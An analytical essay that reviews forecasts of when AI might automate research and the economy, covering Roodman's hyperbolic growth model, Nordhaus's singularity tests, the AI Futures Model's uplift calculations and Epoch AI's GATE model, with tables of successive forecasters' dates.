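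In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) rejects Kurzweil's use of his milestones and finds that an S-shaped curve fits them about as well as the runaway curve, and fits the latest point better. The runaway curve predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, each as important as the internet or nuclear energy, but Modis counts none. The S-curve puts the next two in 2033 and 2078. A list drawn up today would almost certainly include AI, probably dated to the early 2020s, which is too late for the runaway curve's first date, 2009, and about ten years too early for the S-curve's.

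### World output since 10,000 BCE

The most careful work of this kind, by David Roodman, uses economic output. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* and a technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), he fitted a hyperbolic model to gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The early figures are rough. For 10,000 BCE, he multiplies 4 million people by a subsistence income of $400 a year.

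Roodman's model adds randomness to the hyperbolic equation. Shocks continually push output up or down, and their effects persist because growth depends on the level of output. For example, a plague delays later inventions, and an early invention brings others forward. He ran the model thousands of times from the same starting point in 10,000 BCE. Output reached infinity by 3000 BCE in one run, but in others it still hadn't by 5000 CE. The historical series stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

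Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. Starting from 2019, though, the chance of never reaching infinity came out at about 1 in 10^69. The median date is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way for the median itself. Other choices of data give other dates:

| Data | b | Median date of infinite output |
|---|---|---|
| World output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 (Roodman's preferred version) | 0.55 | 2047 |
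| World output from 1 million BCE, with one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| World output from 1 million BCE, with yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred version, with the data stopped at 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| The same, with another economist's estimates of early output | 0.52 | 2022 |
| World population only, from 10,000 BCE | about 0.5 | 2175 |

One version gives 2041, the year in which the fifteen-year window closes. The preferred version's date for infinite output has moved sixteen years later as data were added, from 2031 with data up to 2000 (31 years away) to 2047 with data up to 2019 (28 years away).

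The formula 1/(bg) shows why. If world output followed a smooth curve with b at 0.55 that becomes infinite in 2047, it would have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. Output actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average growth rate of 3.7% a year. Using that rate with the same b moves the date to about 2068.

Roodman found the same weakness by fitting the model only to the data before each point and checking it against the next figure. Nineteenth-century growth was faster than in more than 90% of the simulations, and growth since 1990 has been unusually slow.

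He defends the exercise anyway. His best argument is that the steady long-run growth most economists expect arises in standard growth models only because the modeller assumes that some input, usually technology or population, grows steadily by itself. Over thousands of years, every input depends on output, because more output feeds more people, who have more ideas. Once the model includes all those links, steady growth almost never happens, and the economy either explodes or declines.

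### What a curve can establish about a date

Output can't become infinite, so something the model leaves out must become important before that date. Roodman suggests several candidates. Investment and invention take time, but the equation makes their effects instantaneous. People may change how much they save and consume. Production also uses up natural resources, and when Roodman added this depletion to a simulation, output shot up and then collapsed to zero.

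A good fit therefore gives a rough date by which the old pattern has to end, but it doesn't show whether a plateau, a collapse or a large but finite jump in output could follow. Population followed the same kind of curve, and its growth slowed half a century before the date the curve gave.

The formula is more useful as a consistency check. If b is 0.55, a singularity in late 2041 requires the world economy to be growing by about 12% a year now, four times the 3% used above. At 3% growth, b would have to be 2.2, which is higher than any of Roodman's estimates. The nearest, 1.7, comes from fitting the model to income per person, and that fit is so poor that the median simulation explodes by 6600 BCE. So the long record of growth doesn't support a singularity in 2041 unless something changes the relationship between the size of the economy and its growth.

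### Nordhaus's tests

If such a change were under way, economic statistics should eventually show it. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus set out tests for a singularity, which he defines as a point after which improvements in computing and AI make economic growth accelerate sharply. Whether this happens depends mainly on how easily information can replace conventional inputs such as labour. If it replaces them easily, ever cheaper computing can raise the output of everything, but otherwise the inputs that computers can't replace hold growth back.

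Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, because productivity growth was slowing down when it should have been speeding up. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum link post *Are we approaching the singularity?* counts seven tests in his paper, of which five failed and two put the singularity more than a century away.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* lists six indicators from the 2021 version of the paper and follows three of them, along with some of its own. These are its readings for July 2026:

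| Nordhaus's sign of an approaching singularity | Reading in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Not tracked: too hard to measure |
| Productivity growth rises | No break from recent levels |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Rising, as it was before |
| Capital grows relative to output | Not tracked: the ratio could eventually fall |
| Information capital takes a rising share of all capital | Rising on several measures |
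| More productivity growth escapes the official accounts | Not tracked: too hard to measure |

Of the lab's twelve indicators, six are neutral, four give mild evidence of a transformation and two give strong evidence. The lab sees "no decisive evidence" overall. The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both are weaker evidence than their rating suggests, because the lab compares each indicator with its trend level in 2010. A share that has risen steadily for decades can therefore be rated as strong evidence without any recent acceleration.

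Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the lab, was more optimistic in February. He estimated that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade (Fortune, 2026). That would be a real improvement, but one good year can't establish a new trend, and in July the lab found no break in the existing one.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) fitted a simple statistical model to recent American growth. Under this model, a quarter of growth at an annual rate of 5% would not be unusual, but a single quarter at 10% would fall far outside the 99% range. Unless a recovery from a crisis explained it, a quarter at 10% would be good evidence of a new growth regime.

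By that standard, an approaching singularity could show up in the statistics very late. On the curve with b at 2.2, growth is 3% now, 4.5% in late 2031, 9% in late 2036 and 45% one year before output becomes infinite. Quarterly growth would not look clearly abnormal until the mid-2030s. The failed tests are therefore strong evidence against the gradual acceleration that Roodman's model describes, which should already be visible, but much weaker evidence against a sudden one. The case for a sudden acceleration has to rest on evidence about AI itself.

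## The view that machines will outdo every expert within a few years

People who expect superintelligence within a few years look for its first signs inside a handful of AI companies rather than in economic statistics. If AI takes over writing the code at these companies, and then deciding what research to try next, the intelligence explosion that Good described could begin there.

Daniel Kokotajlo summarized the argument in November 2026 in a podcast episode, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, though it could take until 2028 or 2029. Progress would then speed up, probably by a lot. Today's weaknesses, such as AI's need for huge amounts of data, would soon disappear, leaving AIs that learn quickly from any kind of experience.

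The claim that machines will outdo *every* expert depends on that last step. According to Kokotajlo, a machine that excelled only at AI research would soon work out how to build one that could learn surgery.

Kokotajlo gives a better than even chance that AI will surpass any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, the episode's other guest, puts the chance at about 20%.

### From effective compute to superintelligence

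Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues turned this argument into a simulation, the AI Futures Model, which they released in December 2025. The AI Futures Project published a substantial revision in August 2026, with a third set of forecasts from Brendan Halstead.

The simulation's central quantity is effective compute, which combines the number of calculations a company uses to train a model with improvements in its methods. A new method that produces an equally capable model from a tenth of the calculations raises effective compute as much as ten times the hardware would.

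The group's website converts effective compute into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Each tenfold rise in effective compute adds the same number of points. In August the best AI scored 161 and was gaining about 15 points a year. The group admits that it increasingly doubts whether a single number for training compute can determine what a model can do.

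From there the simulation has three stages:

1. **Coding.** Coding tasks vary in difficulty, and AI can do more of them as effective compute rises. People and AI agents together get more code written, which speeds up research. The stage ends with the Automated Coder, AI worth more to a company than its human programmers.
2. **Research.** Someone still has to choose which experiments to run and work out what the results mean. The authors call this skill research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland both estimate that a top researcher's taste is worth about four times a median researcher's. They differ on how steeply AI's taste will improve, and Kokotajlo expects the fastest improvement. The stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher. At that point a company would rather rely on its automated researchers than have the best human team in the world working without AI.
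3. **The intelligence explosion.** AI now does both the coding and the research, so its own improvement sets the pace. It passes TED-AI, the level of the top human experts, and goes on to superintelligence.

The August revision slowed the later stages. Earlier versions let AI benefit from a new method as soon as someone discovered it. In reality, a company first has to train a new model with the method, and including that delay in the simulation made very fast explosions less likely.

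The authors run the simulation many times, drawing new values for the uncertain inputs each time, so the result is a spread of dates. Each author supplies different inputs and then adjusts the result by judgement.

### Three ways to place the Automated Coder

No Automated Coder exists yet, so nobody can directly measure how capable AI must be to count as one. The authors estimate this threshold in three ways, and each author decides how much weight to give each estimate.

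The original version relied on the length of the tasks that AI can complete. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and finds the length at which AI succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. This length, called the time horizon, has grown roughly exponentially. A forecaster can extend the trend to estimate when AI will reach the horizon that an Automated Coder would need.

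The authors disagree about what that horizon is. In the first version of the model, Kokotajlo required a horizon of 3 years and Lifland one of about 125 years. They estimated at the time that the horizon doubled every five and a half months, so AI would need about two and a half years to get from the first figure to the second. They also aren't sure that any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

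They also expect the trend to bend upwards, because steady improvement in how much AI gains from each hour of work would make its time horizon grow explosively. In a toy model, AI begins every task with a head start worth one hour of human work, because it knows so much, but gains less than a person from each further hour. If it gains half as much, the person catches up after 2 hours, so AI's time horizon is 2 hours. If it gains 90% as much, the horizon is 10 hours, and at 99% it is 100 hours. Once AI gains as much from an hour as the person does, the person never catches up and the horizon is infinite.

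A physicist who commented on the model disagreed, in an exchange that AI Futures Project published with its replies. The physicist argued that extra time brings diminishing returns, so the straight lines in the toy model are unrealistic. The physicist also argued that an engineer does perhaps ten years of uninterrupted coding in a whole career, and that AI that could reliably do ten-year tasks would already be superhuman. Ten years seems right as a limit on what an Automated Coder needs, and lowering the requirement from 125 years to ten would bring Lifland's date forward.

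A more damaging objection is that the tasks METR uses are too tidy. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, compares the trend with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Between June and October, the length of task that AI could complete with 80% success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implied. The essay uses little or no data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because Anthropic has released less. This is a serious gap because most of the latest evidence for a speed-up comes from Anthropic.

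Company revenue is the second measure. The leading AI developer's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the capabilities index. The authors extend this relationship to estimate the revenue of a company that had just built an Automated Coder. They assume that revenue is now growing five- to sevenfold a year, slower than Anthropic's recent tenfold growth. At the assumed rates, revenue takes 14 to 17 months to grow tenfold, so a tenfold error in this revenue estimate moves the forecast date by more than a year. Revenue also depends on things other than capability, such as profit margins and how much computing power a company devotes to its customers.

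The authors now give most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI help than without it. Uplift is harder to measure than task length, but they have a much clearer idea of how much uplift an Automated Coder would give than of its time horizon. They also expect uplift's growth to that level to be closer to a plain exponential.

### The uplift calculation

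An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the quantity that grows is uplift minus 1, the extra speed that comes from AI. If it doubles at a steady rate, the wait for an Automated Coder is:

months = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median inputs in August 2026 were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder level, and a doubling time of 5 months. Uplift minus 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, the Automated Coder level would arrive in May 2028. A doubling time of 10 months would move the date to March 2030.

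Some of the other figures that the authors mention give these dates:

| Uplift now | Uplift needed | Doubling time | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 3.5 months | 9 months | May 2027 |
| 2 | 20 | 5 months | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 32 | 5 months | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 months | 42 months | March 2030 |
| 1.04 | 20 | 5 months | 44 months | April 2030 |
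| 1.04 | 20 | 10 months | 89 months | January 2034 |

The 4 in the top row is the average that Anthropic's employees reported in an internal survey in April 2026. Kokotajlo's lower bound, 1.04, comes from a METR study that found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought these estimates were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo also considered a private estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that AI multiplied the labour of AI research as a whole by 1.7. The required uplift of 32 is the full model's median. The authors lower it to 20 because the model ignores the possibility that AI does some coding tasks less efficiently than people.

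The doubling time also depends partly on judgement. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold and doubled about every two months. The authors lengthen this to 3.5 months because the model behind the last jump, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Employees probably exaggerate how much AI helps them, but a constant exaggeration would barely affect the doubling time. Kokotajlo still chose 5 months, partly out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought it was longer.

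Even the bottom row, which combines the lowest uplift with twice Kokotajlo's doubling time, gives a date almost eight years before the fifteen-year window closes. With his other inputs unchanged, the doubling time would have to be about 43 months to push the Automated Coder past the end of 2041. So if the exponential holds, modest changes to the inputs would not put automated coding fifteen years away.

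It might not hold, though. If AI remains unable to do a tenth of an engineer's job, the engineer can never work more than ten times faster, however quickly AI does the rest. An uplift of 20 leaves people with at most 5% of the original work. The full model assumes that AI eventually learns to do every coding task, since its authors find it unrealistic that people would stay better at some of them forever. That is plausible over a long enough period, but the date depends on how long AI takes to learn the last few tasks, and today's uplift is very little help in predicting that.

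### What the model leaves out

The authors are unusually open about what is missing, and the omissions don't all push the date in the same direction:

- **Data.** The model assumes that training data improves in step with algorithms. Lifland guesses that modelling data properly would make the dates a bit later.
- **Hardware and the wider economy.** AI could also design chips, help to make them and automate other industries. Including this would shorten the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence. Halstead thinks it would make a wait of five years or more between Automated Coder and TED-AI quite unlikely.
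- **Measured research taste.** The model doesn't use it as a sign of timing. Early results from the evaluation group P-Zero Research put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts on research tasks with checkable answers, which points to earlier dates.
- **Trustworthiness.** Technical skill may improve faster than AI's judgement and alignment. Uplift could then stall, because engineers would have to keep checking the work.
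- **Recent investment.** The inputs date from December 2025, and Halstead has since come to expect more spending on data centres.
- **Steps that have to happen one after another.** Real AI research has more of these than the model. To allow for them, Halstead imposes a minimum of six months between Automated Coder and TED-AI in a quarter of his simulations.
- **Mistakes that nobody has noticed.** Until August the missing training delay was one of these.

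Halstead's inputs gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. That felt overconfident to him, so he lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Halstead, one of the three forecasters, therefore left a one in five chance that even automated coding would take more than eight years.

Since August, the forecasts have also been conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention, for example, to slow it down. Before that, the group's documents implied that the forecasts allowed for such delays, but some of the authors had been assuming there would be none. Anyone who thinks a treaty or a long pause is likely should expect later dates than the authors give.

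### How the forecasts have moved since 2021

AI Futures Project keeps a record of its authors' past median forecasts for AGI, which it defines as TED-AI. The last row of this table applies the shift of about a year and a half that the group announced in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026).

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
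| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 by December | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland's median moved about 27 years closer in five years. In 2021 he discounted short forecasts because he thought AI attracted people inclined to believe them. Then AI did much better than he had expected on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and later on tests of AI research. Kokotajlo had already made a similar move. His records imply a median of roughly 2070 in 2018, and by late 2020 he gave even odds that a "point of no return" would come by 2030. Since 2021 his median has stayed between 2027 and 2030.

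Both medians moved later during 2025, as the group corrected its earlier model and built the new one, and as progress fell somewhat behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In the spring of 2026 they moved earlier again. METR's time horizons were growing faster than the group had assumed, and Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the horizon he required from three years to one. His median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

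The August revision brought the dates only slightly closer. Kokotajlo found it striking that his three methods, based on task length, uplift and revenue, produced much the same answer. He also noted that events had moved at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which pointed to an Automated Coder in mid-2027. But he had guessed the inputs for all three methods himself, and the group concedes that its authors may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views.

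Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts remained about as many years apart as before, even though they used the same model and data. When a reader pointed this out, Lifland agreed that it was somewhat concerning.

### The November revision

Less than three months later, all of them had changed their minds. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development by much. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. Their estimates of the chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028 range from 35% to 65%, so some of them think it more likely than not to arrive within about a year.

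The main cause was a METR report estimating that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. This is a much bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because research also needs computing power, which faster employees don't supply. In August, Kokotajlo had forecast a less than 4% chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November.

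The authors then estimated the date of the Superhuman AI Researcher by several methods:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in employees' reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the rising level of automation in Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each index point on the speed of research | July or December 2027 |
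| Use a toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which assumes that better software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it appears in the table, because most of them depend on the recent record of one company, Anthropic. If Anthropic has just had an unusually good few months, those methods would all be wrong together. The February date is the least reliable, because it comes from a small fraction of the runs of a model that its authors now believe was wrong in some way they haven't identified. It also moves later if the runs have to match the slower pace estimated for May. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up at Anthropic as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

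The revision is also hard to reconcile with the uplift calculation from August, which puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in May 2028 with Kokotajlo's inputs. The authors now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, at least several months before then.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly review of AI news on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, thinks that forecasters were right to bring their dates forward but that some went too far. He suspects that many people were catching up on evidence they should have taken seriously months earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He advises preparing both for a wild 2027 and for a world that still looks mostly normal in 2029.

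### What the heads of the companies expect

The people who run the leading laboratories have given similar dates, some of them before the events of 2026. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, or by the spring of 2030. That October Sam Altman said OpenAI had an internal goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 but might fail completely, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*.

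Anthropic made the boldest prediction, that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027, which is now only a few months away. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to make the prediction precise enough to test and judged it unlikely to come true.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, was less exact in an interview early in 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He described models progressing from the level of a bright school pupil to that of a student, and then to that of a professional with a doctorate. He thought this progress would lead to what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" in a few years. He put the chance of getting there within ten years at 90%, according to the summary in Don't Worry About the Vase's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*.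 His main doubt was about work that is hard to check, since AI learns best where a computer can mark the answers.

Amodei's 90% estimate is more informative about the fifteen-year window than his hope for the next few years. It leaves at most a 10% chance that the geniuses arrive after early 2036, which is almost six years before the window closes.

These executives know things that outsiders don't, but they also need investors to believe in fast progress. AI Futures Project sensibly gives such predictions a little weight. It reasons that if nobody inside the companies expected automated coding by 2029, that would be good evidence against it, so the fact that some do must count slightly in favour.

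### Patel's change of mind

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Amodei, has no AI company to promote, and for a year and a half he argued that AI couldn't replace most office workers because it doesn't learn on the job as people do. Early in 2026 he would probably have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

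Patel cites direct signs that AI is speeding up research. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, compared with under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. That figure measures how much researchers used, though, and they could have wasted a good deal of it.

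But AI's progress in mathematics did more to persuade him. In 2023 AI couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 it could solve hardly any problems from a school competition, and in 2025 it reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In September 2026 it solved the Navier–Stokes problem after 88 hours of work.

The philosopher Toby Ord points out that proving theorems is only part of mathematics, and that there is very little evidence that AI can ask deep questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters much less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, and often value a proof mainly for the ideas it produces. AI companies want a training method that works, whether or not anyone understands why. Trying thousands of combinations of known ideas could therefore be an excellent way to improve AI, even though it would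 be a poor way to do mathematics.

His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers at Google published in 2017. Its main ingredient, a technique called attention, was already known. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, argues that someone could have combined the existing techniques two years earlier. If other valuable combinations remain unnoticed, AI that can run without rest and was trained on far more text than anyone could read should find them quickly.

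The comparison with mathematics is weakest when it comes to checking results. A computer can verify a finished proof with little computing power, but a company can't be sure that a training method works at the largest scale until it has done a large training run. AI can suggest methods much faster than any company can test them, so computing power may limit progress in a way that it didn't in mathematics.

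In a follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel still calls it totally wrong to conclude that a system like GPT-6 could automate all office work. But he now thinks that AI can take over AI research without first learning on the job as people do, and that this research would then give AI the ability to do every other job. An office worker's disappointment with today's AI therefore doesn't refute his forecast, which doesn't require AI to do that worker's job until after it has taken over its own development.

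## The view that full automation comes around 2040, through the whole economy

Ege Erdil, who debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast, expects machines to take over all work and economic growth to become explosive as a result. His median date for full automation is 2040, just inside the fifteen-year window. He developed this view with Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett when all three worked at Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI. Erdil and Besiroglu then founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and Erdil has since moved to Google DeepMind.

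Kokotajlo thinks AI will take over AI research first and then quickly learn everything else. Erdil and his former colleagues expect an equally large change, but they think AI will spread through the economy job by job, with the proceeds paying for the computing power that the next jobs require. Besiroglu told Patel in April 2025 that talk of an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Physical power rose sharply, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities changed at the same time, and the growth came from the combination.

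### Why it would take until about 2040

A chess grandmaster is far better at chess than a club player, but the two walk and pick up cups about equally well. Erdil infers that evolution has refined abilities like movement, perception and carrying out everyday plans the most, which is why nearly everyone is good at them. Evolution has had little time to improve our ability at chess or algebra, so machines can overtake us at these fairly easily. This is a version of Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. If it is right, AI's success in mathematics is a poor guide to when it will be able to do an ordinary job.

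Erdil gave examples in a conversation with Barnett that Epoch AI published early in 2025. In one puzzle, only one of sixteen files contains a password, and whenever a file is empty, all the lower-numbered files are empty too. The password must therefore be in the last file, but language models opened files at random. In another puzzle, finding the password among ten files pays $3 and opening each file costs $1. A sensible person would decline to play, but the models played and lost money.

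Those examples are nearly two years old, and the argument about acting over long periods is much weaker now. An AI that works on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours and solves it can clearly stick to a plan. Erdil could reply, as he did when Patel brought up the computer game StarCraft, that this is one narrow environment. He proposed a broader test in which an AI plays a newly released game from the online shop Steam that it has never seen. In April 2025 he thought AI was very far from passing this test, and Besiroglu said that a pass would change his mind substantially. Erdil now expects AI to beat any game on Steam in 2027. Anyone who expects such evidence within a year or so should already have moved their forecast most of the way towards an earlier date.

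Their next argument concerns computing hardware. Besiroglu estimated that the computing power behind the largest models had risen by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) since AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Over that period, AI had gained about three big abilities, or one for every three orders of magnitude: complex games, then language, then abstract reasoning with code and perhaps mathematics. He thought computing power could grow by only three or four more orders of magnitude before data centres, power supply and chip factories took up a sizeable share of world output. At the same rate, that would add one more ability, but he named several that AI still lacked, such as staying coherent over very long tasks and understanding images and sound as fully as people do.

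Barnett does the same count and gets an earlier date, because he thinks only one or two major abilities may be missing. At one every three years, two would take until about 2031. Erdil suspects more are missing, since solving one problem in AI tends to expose another that nobody had noticed.

Nobody has a rule for where one ability ends and the next begins, so the count can't settle much. Patel also objected that teaching a language model to chat, and later to reason, took only around 1% more computing power on top of its original training. Besiroglu answered that these steps look cheap only because years of work on chips, data and software came first, and that in 2015 they would have been impossible. He is right about 2015. But the chips, data and software now exist, so the next step could be cheap as well. Erdil's answer to that was the chess and Go program AlphaZero, which looked like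 a general foundation at the time, until people tried to extend it to mathematics and got poor results. (AI has since mastered a great deal of mathematics, though with language models.)

Erdil told Patel that jobs are also more complicated than they look from outside. Booking flights and hotels, which is what people imagine a travel agent does, takes up a small part of the agent's time, so a machine that did it perfectly would leave most of the job. He thinks this view of jobs is one of the main differences between his outlook and that of people with earlier dates.

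Lastly, Erdil and Barnett expect AI's largest economic effect to come from doing routine work, and a smaller one from genius-level science in data centres. Workers worldwide earn around $50 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, and most of them do routine work. Erdil and Barnett seem right about where the income is, but that is weak evidence about which work AI will automate first. Kokotajlo's argument requires only that AI companies automate their own research early, which they have strong reason to try even if that research is a small part of the economy.

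### The GATE model

Epoch AI turned the idea of automation paying for more automation into a simulation, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which *GATE* (2025) describes in full. It works as a loop:

1. **Investment buys compute.** At the start, a dollar buys hardware that performs about 10^18 calculations a year. Research spending improves chips (by 27.5% a year at first) and algorithms (70%), but both slow down as they approach physical limits. Building hardware in a hurry costs disproportionately more, and about 30% of it wears out or becomes obsolete each year.
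2. **Compute automates tasks.** The model ranks all the tasks in the economy from easiest to hardest for AI. Past a certain threshold, every tenfold increase in effective compute automates the same additional share of them, until none are left. If five such increases separated the threshold from full automation, each would automate a fifth of the tasks that people still did at the start. Compute also runs the "digital workers" that do the automated tasks.
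3. **Automation raises output.** Digital workers make automated tasks abundant. The tasks that only people can do then hold production back, by an amount that depends on how easily the economy can make do with less of them.
4. **Output pays for more investment.** An imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption and investment so as to give people the best stream of consumption over time. As output grows, there is more to invest, and the loop starts again.

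Once digital workers can do everything, the economy in the model can expand roughly as fast as it can build chips and other capital.

The main results are economic growth of about 30% a year and full automation within decades. Even when the planner is unsure how much of the economy AI can ever automate, it invests more than a fifth of each year's output in AI, according to Epoch AI's review of 2025.

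### What the results depend on

The growth figures are very sensitive to step 3. Suppose AI does a share f of all tasks, with as many digital workers as anyone could want, while the stock of buildings and ordinary machinery stays fixed. The model's equations then limit how much output can rise, compared with an economy that has no automation:

largest possible multiple = (1 − f)^(−0.65/r)

Here 0.65 is labour's weight in production, and r measures how much tasks that lag behind the rest hold back the economy. The default for r is also 0.65, and users can raise it to 5. If displaced workers all move to the remaining human tasks, the multiple rises by a further factor of (1 − f)^(−0.65).

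| Share of tasks automated | r = 0.65, workers move | r = 0.65, workers stop working | r = 5, workers move | r = 5, workers stop working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 45 | 10 | 6 | 1.35 |
| 99% | 2,000 | 100 | 36 | 1.8 |

In the row for 90%, if automation reached that level over fifteen years, growth could be about 29% a year in the first column and about 2% in the last, even though the AI is equally capable in both. The default setting comes from studies of past economies, in which no technology had made most tasks almost free, so it could easily be wrong by a lot.

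The investment figures depend on the model's planner. In one set of results, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion. Epoch AI noted that this is far more than OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project. It is also more than eighty times the roughly $300 billion a year that the model assumes the world was already spending on computing hardware and on research into chips and algorithms. The planner invests this much because it knows exactly how much compute full automation takes and collects all the benefits for society. Real companies don't know how much compute it takes or whether a competitor will get the profits. Optional settings can make the planner uncertain or make it undervalue research, but they don't represent competition between companies.

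The model omits some of Erdil's reasons for expecting a long wait. It ranks tasks by a single kind of difficulty and doesn't distinguish mental from physical work, a simplification that *GATE* calls likely to be especially consequential. It also leaves out shortages of training data and delays in moving data between chips, and those delays could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 calculations. Adding any of these would probably delay full automation in the model. The simulation therefore supports Erdil's claim that broad automation could produce explosive growth, but it supports a date of 2040 much less strongly.

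The model also can't be used to test whether software research alone could cause runaway progress, because its default settings nearly rule that out. Under those settings, doubling the money spent on software research speeds it up by only 10%, and each improvement makes the next one harder to find. After software becomes ten times more efficient, spending has to rise about 190-fold to keep progress at the same percentage rate.

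That figure is so high partly because the model assumes that extra money buys extra researchers slowly, which is true of human researchers. Without this assumption, research effort would need to rise only about sixfold. Software that is ten times more efficient could run ten times as many AI researchers on the same chips, which would be more than enough unless their experiments also needed more chips.

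Other omissions make the model too cautious. It leaves out AI-driven progress in technology outside computing. Including such progress would often produce the hyperbolic growth that Roodman found in the historical record, and a planner can't sensibly maximise consumption that becomes infinite. The model also omits superintelligence. Once AI in the model can do every task people do, further training gains nothing and stops. The model can therefore date when the economy will no longer need human workers, which is close to Growiec and Prettner's singularity, but it can't date Good's or Vinge's.

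### How the dates moved

Before Erdil studied AI closely, he might have guessed that growth of 30% a year was two centuries off. These are the later forecasts, with Besiroglu's and Barnett's for comparison:

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Event | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Erdil | AI can do any job that people can do remotely | About 2063 |
| Early 2025 | Erdil | The same | About 2055 |
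| Early 2025 | Erdil | US growth above 5% for several years running | 2055–2060 |
| Early 2025 | Barnett | US growth above 5% | 2035–2040 |
| Early 2025 | Barnett | Growth of 30% a year | About 2045 |
| April 2025 | Erdil | AI can do literally all remote work | About 2045 |
| April 2025 | Besiroglu | The same | About 2040 |
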